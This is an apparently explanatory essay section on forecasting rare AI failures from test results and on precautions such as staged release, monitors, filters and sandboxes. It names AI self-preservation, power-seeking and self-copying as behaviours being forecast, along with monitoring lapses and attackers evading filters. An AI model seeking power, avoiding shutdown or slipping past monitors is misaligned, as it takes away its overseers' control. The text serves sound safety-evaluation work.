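### Forecasting the worst query in 100,000

Jones and colleagues address the fact that a model handles far more queries in use than in testing. A run of 1,000 tests without a failure gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is consistent with anything from no failures to about 300 in the next 100,000 queries. To learn more from each test, they measure how close the model came to failing. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the elicitation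 probability is 0.0001, although a single try would almost always produce a refusal.

Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the highest scores, the score of Q(n) rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

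Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line holds, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to about 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 0.017, or one bad answer in 60 tries, even though the testers never saw a query nearly that bad.

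Jones and colleagues assume that the tail of the distribution is regular. They extend a line from fairly bad queries to very bad ones, whereas SPIN extends a curve from past days to future ones. They have a theoretical reason for this, since under fairly general conditions the extremes of a large sample follow one of three patterns, one of which, the Gumbel, produces the straight line.

The method was tested on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had a larger average error. Its forecasts were too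 low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Underestimates are the errors that matter for safety. A forecast that is too low 34% of the time would need a considerable margin added to serve as a 95% upper limit. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for later work.

They also forecast whether a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of such a choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test set had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18.

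The line can mislead if the worst queries differ in kind from the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always makes the model fail. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, and in that case the phrase has no effect on the ten highest scores. Among 100,000 queries in use, there is about an 86% chance that at least one contains the phrase.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on increases in scale of up to a thousandfold, drawing the test queries and later queries from the same source. They didn't study changes in the kind of query, and the attackers in their experiments didn't adapt. Their method therefore reduces the number of tests a developer needs, but not the share of conditions in use that go untested.

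### Testing, releasing, watching and restricting

Suppose a developer has run 10,000 tests without a failure and expects a million uses, 1% of them unlike anything tested. In the worst case, the system fails on all of that 1%. The table shows how many failures to expect under different precautions.

| Precaution | Failures in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | 10,300 |
| Tests based on real use, covering half of the untested share | 5,300 |
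| A filter that refuses 90% of unfamiliar requests | 1,300 |
| A monitor that leads to withdrawal after 50,000 uses | 515 |
| A first release limited to 10,000 uses, then a review | 103 |
| The same limited release, with the filter | 13 |

**Realistic tests.** Developers can draw test queries from earlier usage or from a small trial with real users. This reduces the untested share and may make tests harder for a model to recognise. The figure of 5,300 depends on the system passing the new tests as cleanly as the old ones, and on next year's users behaving like those in the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a trial doesn't account for changes over time.

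In a staged release, the developer gives the system to a few users and adds more if nothing goes wrong. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has had 10,000 uses without a failure, and about which nothing else is known, has only a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000 without one. For a 95% chance, the next stage can have only about 526 uses. If every stage is sized this way, total uses grow by about 5% per stage. The developer then needs some 90 stages to reach a million uses, and the chance of completing them all without a failure is still only 1%. Small stages limit how many people a failure reaches before someone can respond, but they don't make the system safer.

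The developer also has to assume that later users resemble earlier ones, but early users may be volunteers or trusted partners, who are less likely to attack the system. Failures must also come to light before the next stage begins. If an AI model writes code with a security hole that nobody exploits for a year, the developer may see no failures at any stage. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini mention the option of accepting a laxer safety requirement early in a system's life. They add that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which can't be settled by technical evidence.

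A betting monitor can limit false alarms without any assumption about change, but it helps only if it receives results early enough for someone to prevent further harm. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during use, which could give a warning before the first actual failure. The monitor must also cover all use. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the lapses that the company disclosed in August, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

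A developer can restrict an AI system's operation to keep some changes in the environment from reaching it. This enforces some of the regularity that the developer would otherwise have to assume. The precautions above, by contrast, let the environment change and are ways to learn about the change or react to it. For example, a developer can run an AI agent in a sandbox (a closed environment without access to outside systems), allow it to use only the tools it had in testing, or refuse requests unlike the tested ones. The filter in the table cuts the untested share from 1% to about 0.1%.

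Limiting how often a system receives inputs can also make testing feasible. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives ten inputs per second, testers need over a million years to check the one-in-a-billion requirement. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, they need 1.3 years. A program that recommends one insulin dose a day could work within that limit, but an aircraft can't wait a day between control decisions. Someone would still have to work out whether each answer was correct, which may take much longer than a tenth of a second.

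Filters and sandboxes limit what a system can do. A filter that refuses unfamiliar requests will refuse some harmless and valuable ones, and a sandboxed agent can't book a flight. The developer also has to assume that the filter or sandbox works. Testers estimate a filter's failure rate from past requests, but attackers may search for new requests that the filter mistakes for familiar ones.

A barrier that perfectly limits a system's output may not keep the system safe if the environment changes. Suppose an insulin pump can never deliver more than 10 units at once, whatever the program recommends. The clinic knows without any statistics that no software error can cause a larger dose. But if the patient's insulin sensitivity doubles, 10 units lower glucose as much as 20 did before, even though the cap still works as designed. To call 10 units safe, the clinic also needs a limit on how fast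 the patient's body can change.
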